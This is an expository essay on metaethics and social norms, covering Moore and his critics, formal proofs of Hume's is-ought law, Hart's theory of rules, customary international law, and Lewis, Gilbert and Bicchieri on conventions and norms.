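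Someone can accept Hume's law and reject Moore's thesis. Suppose she thinks that "good" means "pleasant". She can agree that "this is good" doesn't follow from "this is pleasant" unless she adds her definition as a premise, as with Fritz the bachelor. Hume's law doesn't imply that her definition is false.

One can also accept Moore's thesis without accepting Hume's law. "Red" does not mean "scarlet", since bricks are red but not scarlet, yet anything scarlet must be red. Similarly, certain facts might guarantee an obligation even though "obligatory" does not mean that those facts hold. The step from "scarlet" to "red" depends on the meanings of the words, so the example doesn't refute a law about logical form. But Moore could be right about goodness whether or not logicians find an argument from facts to an "ought" that is valid by its form.

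Moore held that moral judgements are neither definable in other terms nor derivable from facts. His argument is also a problem for Hume, or at least for the defence of Hume that reduces obligation to approval from a common point of view. Moore says that if good were a feeling, we could still ask whether that feeling was good.

### Frankena's reply

In *The Naturalistic Fallacy* (1939), the American philosopher William Frankena objected that Moore assumes what he has to prove. A naturalist, who identifies goodness with some natural property such as pleasantness, thinks that the question "it's pleasant, but is it good?" is closed. Moore insists that it is open, but that is what they disagree about. Wikipedia's *Definist fallacy* traces the term "definist fallacy" to the same article, in which Frankena generalised Moore's charge to cover the definition of any property in terms of another. Such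 a definition is a mistake only if the two properties are different, so Moore must show that they differ before he can call it a fallacy.

Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, likewise concludes that Moore has shown some naturalists to be inconsistent but has not disproved naturalism. A writer who defines "good" as "pleasant" and then announces that pleasure is good has said only that pleasure is pleasant. She can keep her definition without inconsistency if she stops announcing that pleasure is good.

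Moore replied to Frankena that "pleasure is good" looks nothing like "a bachelor is an unmarried man". But a correct analysis need not be obvious. A child who can pick out circles may never have noticed that every point on a circle is equally far from the centre, and might sensibly ask whether it is. So a question can seem open to someone who uses a word competently even when the word's meaning settles the answer. W. D. Ross had already argued on Moore's side in 1930. He said that we come to see that a correct analysis is correct, but that however long we think about "good" and "pleasant", we don't come to see that they mean the same thing.

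Ross's argument has more force against some definitions than others. A child who thinks about the definition of a circle becomes more confident that it is right, but anyone who thinks about "obligatory means generally expected" soon doubts it, because they remember people who expected terrible things of one another. With a complicated definition, such as one about what fully informed people would agree to expect, it is harder to tell whether the question is open or we just haven't thought about it for long enough.

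### Water and H2O

In the 1970s philosophers began to raise a different objection. They granted that "good" doesn't mean the same as any word for a natural property, but denied that goodness must therefore be a separate property. "Water" and "H2O" don't mean the same either, and in 1700 "this is water, but is it H2O?" would have been an open question. Yet chemists found by experiment that water is H2O. Perhaps goodness is likewise identical to some natural property, and obligation to some social one. Moore had overlooked this possibility because he did not distinguish concepts from properties.

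The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to the comparison of "good" with "water". Derek Parfit argued that the idea of water already has a gap in it, because water is whatever stuff explains how lakes and rivers behave, and H2O fills that gap. He thought that the idea of goodness has no such gap. Horgan and Timmons imagine two worlds in which different properties play the explanatory role that supposedly fixes what "good" refers to. If a speaker in one world calls something good and a speaker in the other denies it, they seem to contradict each other. But if "good" worked like "water", they would not, because they would be talking about different properties.

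These replies show that goodness may not be much like water, but they rely on judgements about meaning that a determined naturalist can question. Philosophers disagree about whether the open question argument succeeds. Some later philosophers explained its appeal differently from Moore, holding that to judge something good is partly to be moved to pursue it, while to judge it pleasant or popular is not. On that account, the newcomer's question stays open because she can know everything about the passengers' expectations and still have to decide whether to talk.

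Even if the comparison with water works, it does not rescue the claim that being obligatory is the same property as being generally expected. If water is H2O, there can't be any water that isn't H2O. Likewise, if the two properties were the same, everything generally expected would be obligatory, including dodging the fare in a carriage where everyone does. This objection is better than the charge of fallacy because it gives a reason to think the properties differ.

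### What a theory of social obligation owes

Many theories that base obligation on social facts do not define "obligatory". A philosopher might hold, for example, that someone who deliberately encourages an expectation ought not to disappoint the people who rely on it without good reason. This is a claim about which acts are obligatory, not about what the word means, so it does not commit Moore's fallacy, just as "this orange is yellow" does not. Moore believed that we could discover which things are good, and he allowed that what most people think good might be good.

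Calling such a theory a naturalistic fallacy therefore does not refute it. But its defender still has to explain which feature of the expectation creates the obligation, and why the fare-dodgers' expectations don't create one.

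## Attempts to prove that no "ought" follows from an "is", since 1960

In a 1949 book, the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's law by arguing that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything that isn't in the premises, so an "ought" in the conclusion must already be in the premises. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, observes that this is true of syllogisms, which were probably what Hume meant by "deduction". In the syllogism "all whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air", the conclusion contains no new terms. But modern logicians recognise many other valid arguments, and in 1960 Prior used some of them to argue that he had been wrong.

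### Prior's dilemma

His best-known example starts with a short argument about tea:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because an "either-or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true. The same sentence then serves as a premise in a longer argument:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
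2. Either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is valid too, since if one half of a true either-or sentence is false, the other half must be true. The English do drink tea, but a valid argument can have a false premise.

If the either-or sentence is normative, the shorter argument goes from a fact about tea to a normative conclusion. If it is descriptive, the longer argument has only descriptive premises and a plainly normative conclusion. Either way, a normative conclusion follows logically from descriptive premises, so the simple form of Hume's law, that this never happens, is false.

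Most people suspect a trick, since nobody could find out how to treat New Zealanders from the shorter argument. But we can't dismiss the either-or sentence as empty, because it can be informative in other arguments. *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (Singer, 2015) repeats an example of Prior's in which the sentence follows from two premises: all New Zealanders drink tea, and anyone who does what is not common in England ought to be shot. Someone who accepted those premises, and didn't know what the English drink, would learn from the conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot if tea-drinking is not common in England.

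The dilemma depends on the assumptions that every sentence is either normative or descriptive and that a sentence keeps the same status in every argument. Several later repairs to Hume's law drop one of these assumptions.

### Replacing the new words

Pigden lets a sentence's status vary with the argument it appears in. He compares Hume's law to the principle that no conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention them. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs." This wouldn't persuade anyone who believes the principle to give it up, because the conclusion would follow just as well with any other animal in place of hedgehogs.

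Pigden calls a word in the conclusion of a valid argument vacuous if the argument stays valid when we replace that word throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type. The "ought" in the shorter tea argument is vacuous. The "ought" in the longer argument is not, because replacing it in the conclusion but not in the premises would make the argument invalid.

His version of Hume's law is that "ought" can't occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it occurs in the premises. This is because validity depends only on logical words such as "or", "not" and "all". If "ought" isn't a logical word and doesn't appear in the premises, a valid argument stays valid when another word replaces "ought" in the conclusion. The same is true of any other non-logical word, such as "hedgehog".

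Prior had thought of this repair, but he believed another of his examples escaped it. "Undertakers are church officers" implies that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. If we replace only one of the two "oughts", the argument becomes invalid. Pigden replies that we should replace both, as we would with any repeated word. The same premise also implies that if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs, and nobody would say that this conclusion describes a conditional way of being a hedgehog.

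The difficulty for Pigden is deontic logic, the study of how "ought" and "permitted" work in arguments. Deontic logicians treat "ought" as a logical word like "not". In their systems, any premise entails that if you ought to keep silent, you are permitted to keep silent. "Permitted" is not vacuous there, because replacing it with "forbidden" would make the argument invalid. Pigden therefore has to deny that deontic logic is really logic. Anyone who finds the step from "ought" to "permitted" as secure as any other will find that hard to accept.

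Gerhard Schurz avoids this drawback in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997). He accepts "ought" as a logical word and looks at what falls within its scope. In the shorter tea argument, that is the shooting of all New Zealanders, and the argument stays valid if we replace "shot" with "pampered". Schurz proved that, in a broad class of logics, the same holds whenever purely descriptive premises entail a conclusion that contains "ought". If a survey of the railway carriage did entail such a conclusion, the argument would stay valid with "talk" in place of "keep silent", so it would not help a newcomer decide which to do.

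Schurz has to begin with a list of normative words, although people who argue about Hume's law often disagree about which words are normative. His result also requires a logic with no principles that lead from what must or can happen to what ought to happen. *Is, Ought, and Cut* (Gratzl and Pavlović, 2023) uses the structure of proofs to show a related result, that in a range of deontic logics purely descriptive premises entail a purely normative conclusion only trivially.

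### Ideal worlds

Prior's trick also works outside morality. In *Barriers to Consequence*, Greg Restall and Gillian Russell (2010) apply it to the principles that facts about particular things never entail a universal claim and that facts about the past never entail a claim about the future. Pigden (2025), reviewing Russell's 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*, gives an example about G. E. Moore, who belonged to a Cambridge society called the Apostles. "Moore was an Apostle" entails "Either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were." Few people would conclude from this that we can learn about all the spies by studying Moore, so Restall and Russell looked for a repair that would save all these principles together.

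They used the models of deontic logic. A model is a simplified picture of what is possible and what is ideal. In the version that Russell later adopted, it consists of:

- a set of possible worlds, each of which is a way things might be;
- one world that counts as the actual one;
- a record of which basic sentences are true in which worlds;
- a selection of one or more worlds as ideal (Russell calls them "superb").

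"It ought to be that she is silent" is true in a model if she is silent in every ideal world. "It is permitted that she is silent" is true if she is silent in at least one ideal world. "Necessarily" and "possibly" work the same way, but they cover all the worlds in the model. An argument is valid if every model that makes its premises true also makes its conclusion true, so one model with true premises and a false conclusion shows that an argument is invalid.

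We can now change which worlds are ideal without changing anything else. "Tea-drinking is common in England" keeps its truth value, because it depends only on the actual world. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" may go from true to false, because one of the newly ideal worlds may contain New Zealanders whom nobody has shot.

In 2010 Restall and Russell called a sentence descriptive if no change to the ideal worlds can make it false. They called it normative if, in every model where it is true, changing the ideal worlds or adding worlds can make it false. On these definitions the either-or sentence is neither. If tea-drinking is common, changing the ideal worlds can't make the sentence false, but if it isn't common, some change will. Restall and Russell therefore gave up the assumption that every sentence is descriptive or normative.

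Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, accepts that a law against deriving "ought" from "is" need not cover odd mixtures such as "the sky is blue or you should not lie". But the same exemption applies to "every citizen ought to vote", which amounts to saying of each person that either she isn't a citizen or she ought to vote. That claim is obviously moral, so a law that doesn't cover whether facts entail it is too weak.

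Vranas also objects that the law is false as it stands. "It is necessary that A" is descriptive on the 2010 definitions, and "it is obligatory that A" is normative. But if A is true in every possible world, it is true in every ideal one, so the descriptive sentence entails the normative one. Vranas regards this as a technical problem and thinks the failure to address citizens is worse.

### The theorem and its exception

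In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), Russell answers both objections. She now calls a sentence normative if it is true in at least one model where changing the ideal worlds would make it false. The either-or sentence and "if Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" both pass this test, which doesn't require a list of normative words. "Either you ought to sit or it is not the case that you ought to sit" contains "ought" twice, but it isn't normative, because it is true in every model.

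Her theorem concerns arguments in which the premises, taken together, are not normative and the conclusion is. Such a conclusion does not follow, unless it stays true in every model of the premises however we change the ideal worlds. The proof takes four lines:

1. Suppose the exception doesn't apply. Then in some model the premises are true, and some change of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false.
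2. Since the premises are not normative, they are still true after the change.
3. So the changed model has true premises and a false conclusion.
4. So the argument is invalid.

The exception is there because of a counterexample George Mavrodes published in 1964. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she can't do. On this view, if the newcomer has violent hiccups and can't be silent, she has no duty to be silent. A conclusion about her obligations then follows from a premise about her body.

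Saying that the absence of an obligation isn't a normative matter doesn't answer every such argument, because related principles, such as the principle that whatever is necessary is permitted, have conclusions that don't deny anything. Russell thinks it more honest to accept these arguments as valid and to limit Hume's law. In her models, every ideal world is a possible world. If the newcomer is silent in no possible world, she is silent in no ideal world, whichever possible worlds we choose as ideal.

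Russell supports the exception by comparing "ought" with "I", in an example adapted from David Lewis. Two gods live on different mountains. Each knows every truth that can be stated without words like "I" and "here", but neither can work out which of the gods he is. Yet if all gods live on mountains, each can conclude "I live on a mountain". Such truths usually leave open who is speaking, but this conclusion is true whichever god says it.

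The shorter tea argument also falls under the exception, because if tea-drinking is common, the either-or sentence is true whichever worlds we count as ideal. The longer argument isn't a counterexample either, because its premises taken together are normative. If we count some worlds with living New Zealanders as ideal, its two premises, "tea-drinking is not common" and the either-or sentence, can't both be true.

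A model counts as a change of itself, so whenever the theorem's exception applies, the conclusion is true in every model of the premises and the argument is valid. The proof shows that the reverse also holds for descriptive premises. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out any valid argument. It is useful because it describes the valid ones. Facts alone entail only those "oughts" that would hold whichever worlds were ideal. This is weaker than the slogan "no ought from an is", but it still raises a problem for most arguments that derive obligations from what people do.

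### The carriage again

A model whose actual world matches the carriage survey can contain some worlds in which the newcomer keeps quiet and others in which she chats to her friend. If she keeps quiet in every ideal world, it is true that she ought to. Counting one of the chatting worlds as ideal makes it false that she ought to keep quiet, but changes nothing in the actual world, so all four survey figures are still correct. The survey therefore doesn't entail that she ought to keep quiet.

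The belief of the 61 passengers who favour silence doesn't help derive an obligation to be silent, even though a report of it contains the word "ought". "These passengers believe one ought to be silent" is true because of what they think in the actual world, and changing which worlds are ideal does not change that. Russell's logic has no operator for belief, so it would treat the report as a single basic sentence. A richer logic would have to separate the standard the passengers accept from the one that determines whether they are right, because otherwise nobody in its models could have a false moral belief.

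Adding the premise "One ought to do what the passengers believe one ought to do" would help derive an obligation from the survey results, and so would adding "The passengers are right about this". But both premises can become false when the ideal worlds change, so they are normative bridge premises rather than further survey results.

Singer explains why such arguments can't serve as advice. He treats each possibility as a world paired with a norm, which is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. A sentence is descriptive if its truth in a world doesn't depend on which norm is paired with that world. He imagines Rachel, who can't decide whether to give to charity. At least two pairs remain open for her, one whose norm requires her to give and another whose norm permits her to keep her money. To decide, she has to rule one out.

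Suppose she already accepts the descriptive premises of a valid argument. The premises are then true in both of her pairs. Since the argument is valid, so is the conclusion, and accepting it rules out neither pair. Singer's version of Hume's law is therefore that no valid argument leads from descriptive premises to a *relevantly* normative conclusion, one that restricts what ought to be done in the situations the premises describe. The conclusion of the shorter tea argument restricts what ought to be done only in worlds where tea-drinking isn't common.

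This also answers an example that Russell credits to Gideon Rosen. Let "to flurg" mean to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. If Lauren is in front of children, it follows that she ought not to flurg. This holds under every norm because she can't tell what counts as flurging until she knows what one ought not to do in front of children, so it only looks like a duty derived from a fact.

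Singer can count "all citizens ought to vote" as normative, but in return he has to accept that the conclusions his law forbids depend on the premises. He argues that some such concession is unavoidable, because Prior's dilemma defeats any law that sorts every sentence into one of two fixed classes and forbids all arguments from one class to the other.

### Who decides which models to allow?

Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* (2017), raise a more basic objection to Singer and to the 2010 paper by Restall and Russell. They point out that we could pair worlds with octopuses instead of norms and prove the same theorem, so the proof itself contains nothing about ethics. The theorem bears on ethics only if the formal definitions pick out the sentences that really are descriptive and normative, which depends on which combinations of facts and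 norms the models include.

Woods and Maguire consider a conventionalist who thinks that, as a matter of meaning, the norms in force in a world are the ones that match how people there behave. She therefore rules out pairing a world in which everybody avoids and condemns stealing with a norm that recommends stealing. This means that "people avoid stealing and condemn it" is not true under every norm, so this report of behaviour is normative by Singer's definition. On Singer's account, the conventionalist respects the is-ought gap even though she denies that there is any gap between custom and obligation. Woods and Maguire say the same of John Searle's view that the meaning of "promise" links certain utterances to obligations.

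They also find the opposite error, where Singer has to class moral claims as descriptive. Some philosophers hold that a few moral claims are true by virtue of their concepts, for example that it is wrong to torture someone just because he has inconvenienced you. Such a claim would hold under every norm, so Singer would have to call it descriptive. If all that Bob has ever done is inconvenience you, "it is wrong to torture Bob" would be descriptive too.

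Russell's 2022 paper has a similar weakness. Her proof lets us count any non-empty set of worlds as ideal. If customs fixed which worlds were ideal, we could never change which worlds were ideal without changing the customs, and no sentence would count as normative. The theorem would still be true, but it would apply to nothing. Russell accepts that the main danger in changing the logic is that the resulting classification of sentences may be implausible or futile.

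These proofs don't refute someone who thinks that "obligatory" just means "required by local custom", because they assume that norms can vary while customs stay the same. Refuting that view takes a different argument, such as that a reformer can call the local custom wrong without seeming to contradict herself. The proofs do work against someone who admits that "ought" has no such meaning but thinks that enough facts about a custom will yield an obligation by logic alone.

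### What the proofs leave open

Some philosophers have taken Hume's law to show that moral claims don't state facts and can't be true or false. In his review, Pigden argues that Russell's proof doesn't support this view. Essentially the same proof shows that claims about particulars don't entail universal claims and that claims about the past don't entail claims about the future, yet nobody infers that universal claims can't be true. In *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* (2010), Pigden calls his own version of the law "relatively trivial" and says it reveals nothing about the nature of moral concepts.

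Pigden also denies that Hume's law is threatened by supervenience, the thesis that there can't be a moral difference without some non-moral difference. If two carriages were alike in every other respect, including which passengers needed sleep, talking couldn't be wrong in one and harmless in the other. But to infer from a full description of a carriage that talking there is wrong, we would need a premise of the form "if the facts are like this, talking is wrong", and even if that premise is necessarily true, it isn't true by logic. Woods and Maguire answer that if supervenience is a conceptual truth, and the models respect it, then a complete description of a world does entail the moral claims that hold there. They are right about those models, but from supervenience alone we can infer only that the two carriages have the same moral status, not what that status is.

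The proofs don't show that any bridge premise is false. "One ought not to disturb dozens of people without a good reason" is not a truth of logic, but neither is "tea-drinking is common in England", which is true. Pigden points out that the proofs also don't rule out bridge premises that are true by definition, which were Moore's target.

Finally, the proofs cover only deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Most reasonable beliefs have weaker support. For example, a morning train's good record is a reason to expect it to run tomorrow, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Facts about what people do or think might support an "ought" in a similar way. Singer doubts that any general law could rule this out, because someone could always devise a non-deductive logic that allowed the step from "snow is white" to "Rachel ought to donate to charity". He suggests that we would have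 to examine each kind of reasoning separately, and leaves that task to others.

Simple induction does not seem to help the newcomer much. Suppose that on nine other trains most regulars favoured silence and talking was in fact wrong. That is some evidence that talking is wrong on the tenth, where most regulars also favour silence. But "talking was in fact wrong" is a normative statement, so the evidence is not purely descriptive. Without that statement, she has only the surveys, which support a prediction about what the passengers on the next train will think.

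She might do better to ask what explains the passengers' opinion. If 61 people believe that the train is late, the most likely explanation is that it is late and they have looked at the clock. Their belief that one ought to keep silent might come from noticing a real obligation, but it might also come from growing up in quiet households or disliking other people's conversations, and neither of these explanations requires the obligation to exist. To support an "ought" in this way, she would have to find something about their opinion that the obligation explains but upbringing and taste don't.

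## Whether customs and conventions create obligations, since 1961

The carriage survey recorded what each passenger does and thinks. Someone who believes that customs bind people may object that this leaves out the custom itself. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to state what must be true of a group for it to have a rule. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a rule gives anyone a duty.

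### Habits and rules

Hart was arguing against the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who had described law as the commands of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. Hart thought a habit was not enough to make a rule. Most people in a town may go to the cinema on Saturday nights, but nobody reproaches a neighbour who stays at home. Where there is a rule, such as the one that men take off their hats in church, people criticise anyone who departs from the pattern and think the criticism justified. They also treat the pattern as a standard for their own conduct. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view.

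*Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (2022) reduces the theory to two conditions: enough members of a population regularly do something, and enough of them take the internal point of view towards doing it. Hart added that a rule imposes an obligation only if people press one another seriously to conform.

The 92 silent passengers meet the condition about behaviour. The 61 who think one ought to be silent may meet the condition about attitudes, and the fact that 40 would object to talking is some evidence that they do. So Hart could say that the carriage has a rule even though the railway never made one.

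### Does a rule give anyone a duty?

The American legal philosopher Dworkin (1972), in *Social Rules and Legal Theory*, says the theory is meant to explain where judges' duties come from. Suppose a statute gives the property of anyone who dies without a will to the next of kin. A judge has a duty to apply it because of a rule that judges must do what the legislature says. The legislature can't be the source of that rule, since its statutes bind judges only if the rule already holds. A constitution might contain the rule, but then something has to oblige judges to follow the constitution.

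Hart stops this regress at the practice of judges, who regularly apply statutes, cite "the rule" that they must, and censure colleagues who don't. Dworkin takes him to mean that this behaviour constitutes the rule and imposes the duty, so that whether the duty exists is simply a matter of fact. If that were right, an obligation would follow from a description of a practice, without any premise linking facts to obligations.

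Dworkin objects that people use the word "rule" to make two different claims. A sociologist who reports that a congregation has a rule about hats means that its members think they have a duty. A churchgoer who cites the rule to a man in a hat means that the man actually has that duty. Hart answers that both refer to the same rule, and that the churchgoer also shows that he accepts it. But the churchgoer's acceptance of the rule doesn't explain why the man should take off his hat.

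The theory also fits some duties badly. A vegetarian who says that nobody has a right to kill animals for food knows, and complains, that society has no such rule. She may want society to adopt one, but her reason is that she thinks the duty already exists. Churchgoers may think they would have a duty not to lie even if most other people lied, but no duty to remove their hats if nobody else did. Dworkin calls the shared view about lying concurrent morality, because people agree about the duty without basing it on their agreement. He calls the shared view about hats conventional morality, because the practice is an essential part of their case for the duty.

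Even duties based on convention can go beyond what people commonly do. Suppose a congregation divides evenly over whether baby boys may wear bonnets in church. No shared behaviour establishes a rule about babies, yet each side believes it is right about what the duty is.

Dworkin argues instead that a practice can help to justify a duty. Once men generally take off their hats in church, keeping one on becomes a way to give offence, and the congregation comes to expect bare heads. The offence and the expectation are good grounds for a duty, but that duty may be narrower or broader than the practice. When men extended certain formal courtesies to women, most people said that women had a right to them, but someone who found the courtesies insulting would say that the practice created no duty. On this account, a custom gives rise to a duty through a principle, such as the one against needless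 offence, and people who deny that the principle applies can reject the duty.

It also follows that a whole population can be wrong about its duties. According to *Rationalizing Practices and the Hermeneutic Challenge*, the collective attitudes of the people who follow a social rule fix what the rule is, so they can't be comprehensively mistaken about it. But their attitudes don't fix whether they ought to follow it.

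Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), objected that Hart's conditions don't separate rules from widely accepted reasons. In a rainy town nearly everyone may carry an umbrella and think anyone who doesn't is a fool, but the town has no rule about umbrellas. Raz also thought Hart had left out what makes a rule matter to somebody deciding what to do. He held that a binding rule is itself a reason to act and a reason to disregard some opposing considerations, and that the mere fact that people follow and accept a rule is not such a reason.

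Hart gave up the theory as an account of morality in a postscript published in 1994, after his death. He kept it for conventional rules, which people accept partly because others conform to them. Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, finds serious problems even in Hart's account of what it is for a society to have a rule, and proposes an "acceptance theory" instead. But Hart's two conditions work well as a rough test for when there is a practice-relative "ought".

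### Custom among states

International courts use something like Hart's test. The statute of the International Court of Justice lists international custom, "as evidence of a general practice accepted as law", among the sources of law. A custom counts as law only if states generally follow it and do so in the belief that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

The court applied this test in 1969 to a dispute over the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged West Germany to accept a boundary equidistant from the coasts, and they cited about fifteen such boundaries elsewhere. The court rejected this argument because nothing showed that the states involved had acted from a sense of legal duty. It observed that governments almost always follow many rules of ceremony and protocol, but out of courtesy, convenience or tradition.

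The requirement of belief creates a circle for any new custom:

1. A practice becomes customary law only when states follow it in the belief that the law requires it.
2. Until it becomes law, the law does not require it.
3. So the states that first hold this belief are mistaken.
4. So new customary law can arise only from a mistake.

States can come to accept new obligations through what they claim and how other states respond. In 1945 President Truman claimed for the United States the resources of the continental shelf off its coasts, though no settled rule gave the country that right. Other governments made similar claims instead of protesting, and within two decades lawyers generally accepted that coastal states had the right and that others had to respect it.

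John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), avoids the circularity by changing what the early states must believe. They judge that it would be good to have some common rule on the matter, and that this practice would be a suitable one if other states adopted it. Both judgements can be true from the start. That states make these judgements is a descriptive fact, but the judgements themselves are normative, so we couldn't find out whether they are correct by surveying governments.

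A settled custom still gives only a legal "ought". In the *Antelope* case of 1825, Chief Justice John Marshall of the United States Supreme Court held that the slave trade did not violate the law of nations, because nations had long practised and assented to it. He thought the trade contrary to the law of nature, and said that a moralist might judge it differently from a jurist.

On the usual view, a state can exempt itself from a custom by objecting persistently while the custom is forming. A state that comes into existence later can't, and lawyers disagree about why the custom should bind it when it never had a chance to object. The newcomer to the carriage similarly had no chance to object.

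### Two drivers

Hart says little about why people keep to a pattern in the first place. The American philosopher David Lewis, who took up Hume's example of the rowers in *Convention* (1969), starts from each person's reasons. Imagine two drivers who approach each other on a road that has no rules. They pass safely if each keeps to her own left or each keeps to her own right, and otherwise they collide. Each gets 1 for matching and 0 for failing to match:

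| | The other keeps left | The other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **She keeps left** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **She keeps right** | 0 each | 1 each |

Let p be the chance that the other driver keeps left. If she keeps left, her expected payoff is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. If she keeps right, it is 1 − p. Keeping left is therefore better when p exceeds one half. In a country where nearly everyone has kept left for years, p may be 0.99.

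Roughly, a convention in Lewis's sense is a regularity that people follow, expect one another to follow, and prefer to follow as long as the others do. There must also be another regularity that could have served instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

The "ought" from the calculation is instrumental because it depends on the driver's wish to match other drivers, which the payoffs represent. Someone who wants to stage a crash for the insurance money has the payoffs reversed, and when p is 0.99 he ought, given his aim, to keep right. Morally, he ought not to do this, but that duty comes from the premise that one ought not to endanger people, and the convention only determines which side of the road is dangerous.

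Lewis thought there was a presumption in favour of conforming to a convention. Someone who conforms does what she herself prefers, given what others do, and also what most of the others want her to do. He assumed that, other things being equal, one ought to do what satisfies both preferences. This is a bridge premise from "is" to "ought", and it is hard to dispute for conventions such as which side of the road to drive on.

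But expectations can also keep a bad convention going. Suppose that matching on the right is worth 3 to each driver and matching on the left only 1. If p is the probability that another driver keeps left, keeping left has an expected payoff of p and keeping right has 3(1 − p), so keeping left is best when p exceeds three quarters. When p is 0.9, the payoffs are 0.9 and 0.3, so each driver should keep left, given her aims, although everyone would gain if they all switched together. Sweden had something like this problem until 1967, when Swedes still drove on the left, mostly in cars with the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. The whole country switched one morning in September, but a driver who had switched alone the day before would have endangered others.

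### Resentment and joint commitment

Lewis's drivers only need to care about getting past each other. In practice people get angry with those who break conventions, and the British economist Robert Sugden made this anger central to *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). When almost everyone follows a convention, people expect others to follow it too, and they resent anyone who harms them by breaking it. Most people also dislike being resented. A convention that began by accident can therefore come to seem morally binding to the people who follow it. This can happen even when the convention favours some of them over others, as with the rule that whoever already holds a thing may keep it.

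Like Hume, Sugden mainly explains why people come to think they ought to comply, which doesn't settle whether they are right. Resentment may be a sign that somebody has behaved badly, but if the 88 passengers who expect silence resented a man for sneezing, he would have done nothing wrong.

Margaret Gilbert thought Lewis had left out what people owe one another. In *On Social Facts* (1989) and later essays, she discusses two people who go for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other may rebuke him, and he can't properly end the walk on his own. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment. Each has openly shown that he is ready to be committed together with the other, and only both of them can cancel the commitment. She thinks a group's conventions work similarly, with the members jointly accepting that "we" are to do a certain thing.

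This explains why a companion may complain when the walk stops, while a stranger who merely predicted that it would continue may not. But Gilbert distinguishes the obligations of joint commitment from moral obligations. She holds that joint commitments can create obligations even when people commit themselves to something wicked or commit under coercion. So someone can admit he has such an obligation and still ask whether, all things considered, he ought to fulfil it.

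It is also hard to say who has made the commitment. The newcomer to the carriage has shown no readiness to commit to anything, and the regulars may have kept quiet for years without conveying anything to one another. *In Defense of the Practice Theory* answers the standard criticisms of Hart with a related idea, group agency, which it takes from Philip Pettit and his co-authors. Judges on a court may well be a group in the required sense, but ninety-two people who happen to catch the same train probably aren't.

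### What makes people comply

*A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) uses Bicchieri's theory of social norms to distinguish practices that look alike from outside. Suppose that most girls in a village marry before they are eighteen. Each girl's parents may have calculated that waiting would raise the dowry, which the paper calls a rational response. They may think early marriage is morally right, or simply do what they learned to do. If they do it because they believe other parents do and would disapprove of a delay, it is a social norm. A convention such as driving on the right requires only the belief about what others do, since drivers keep right to avoid a crash.

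Researchers have to find out whether people would act differently if their expectations changed in order to tell these practices apart. In the formula that Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) give in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, someone who believes that a norm is in force subtracts from her own payoff k times the largest loss that a breach causes to anyone who follows the norm, where k measures how sensitive she is to the norm.

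The dictator game provides a simple case. One person, the dictator, divides some money between herself and a recipient who has no say. If she has 10 dollars, the norm is an equal split, and she gives away x dollars, where x is no more than 5, then her utility is:

(10 − x) − k(5 − x)

Each further dollar she gives costs her 1 and spares her k. If k is greater than 1, she gives 5 dollars, and if it is less than 1, she gives nothing. We can predict from the formula that someone whose k is 0 will keep the money, but we can't work out from it whether he ought to.

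In the dictator game, what people usually do often differs from what they approve of. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* cites a meta-analysis of 131 papers, which found that dictators gave away 28.35 per cent of their money on average and about 64 per cent gave something. According to *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games*, the most common choice is to give nothing, and the second most common is to split the money equally, which is the choice participants approve of.

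Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, used the dictator game to compare the two kinds of expectation. They told one group of dictators that most people in another session had been generous, and another group that most had been selfish. A third group heard that most earlier participants thought a dictator *ought* to be generous, and a fourth that most thought a dictator ought to be selfish. Further groups received both kinds of message, which sometimes conflicted.

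Either kind of message changed what dictators expected and how they divided the money when nothing contradicted it. When the messages conflicted, only the one about what others had done affected their choices. *Do the Right Thing* also reports that dictators' beliefs about what others would do predicted their choices. Once the researchers controlled for those beliefs, beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect. This suggests that people readily drop a norm when they learn that others are breaking it, though it doesn't prove that approval had no influence. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, that compliance eroded quickly when participants didn't know how socially close they were to their peers.

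We can learn much less about duties from the experiment. This recipient loses the same amount however selfish other dictators are. If the dictator owed her half the money before reading the message, the dictator still owes it afterwards. A norm against overfishing would be different, because one boat's restraint may achieve nothing if all the other boats keep overfishing.

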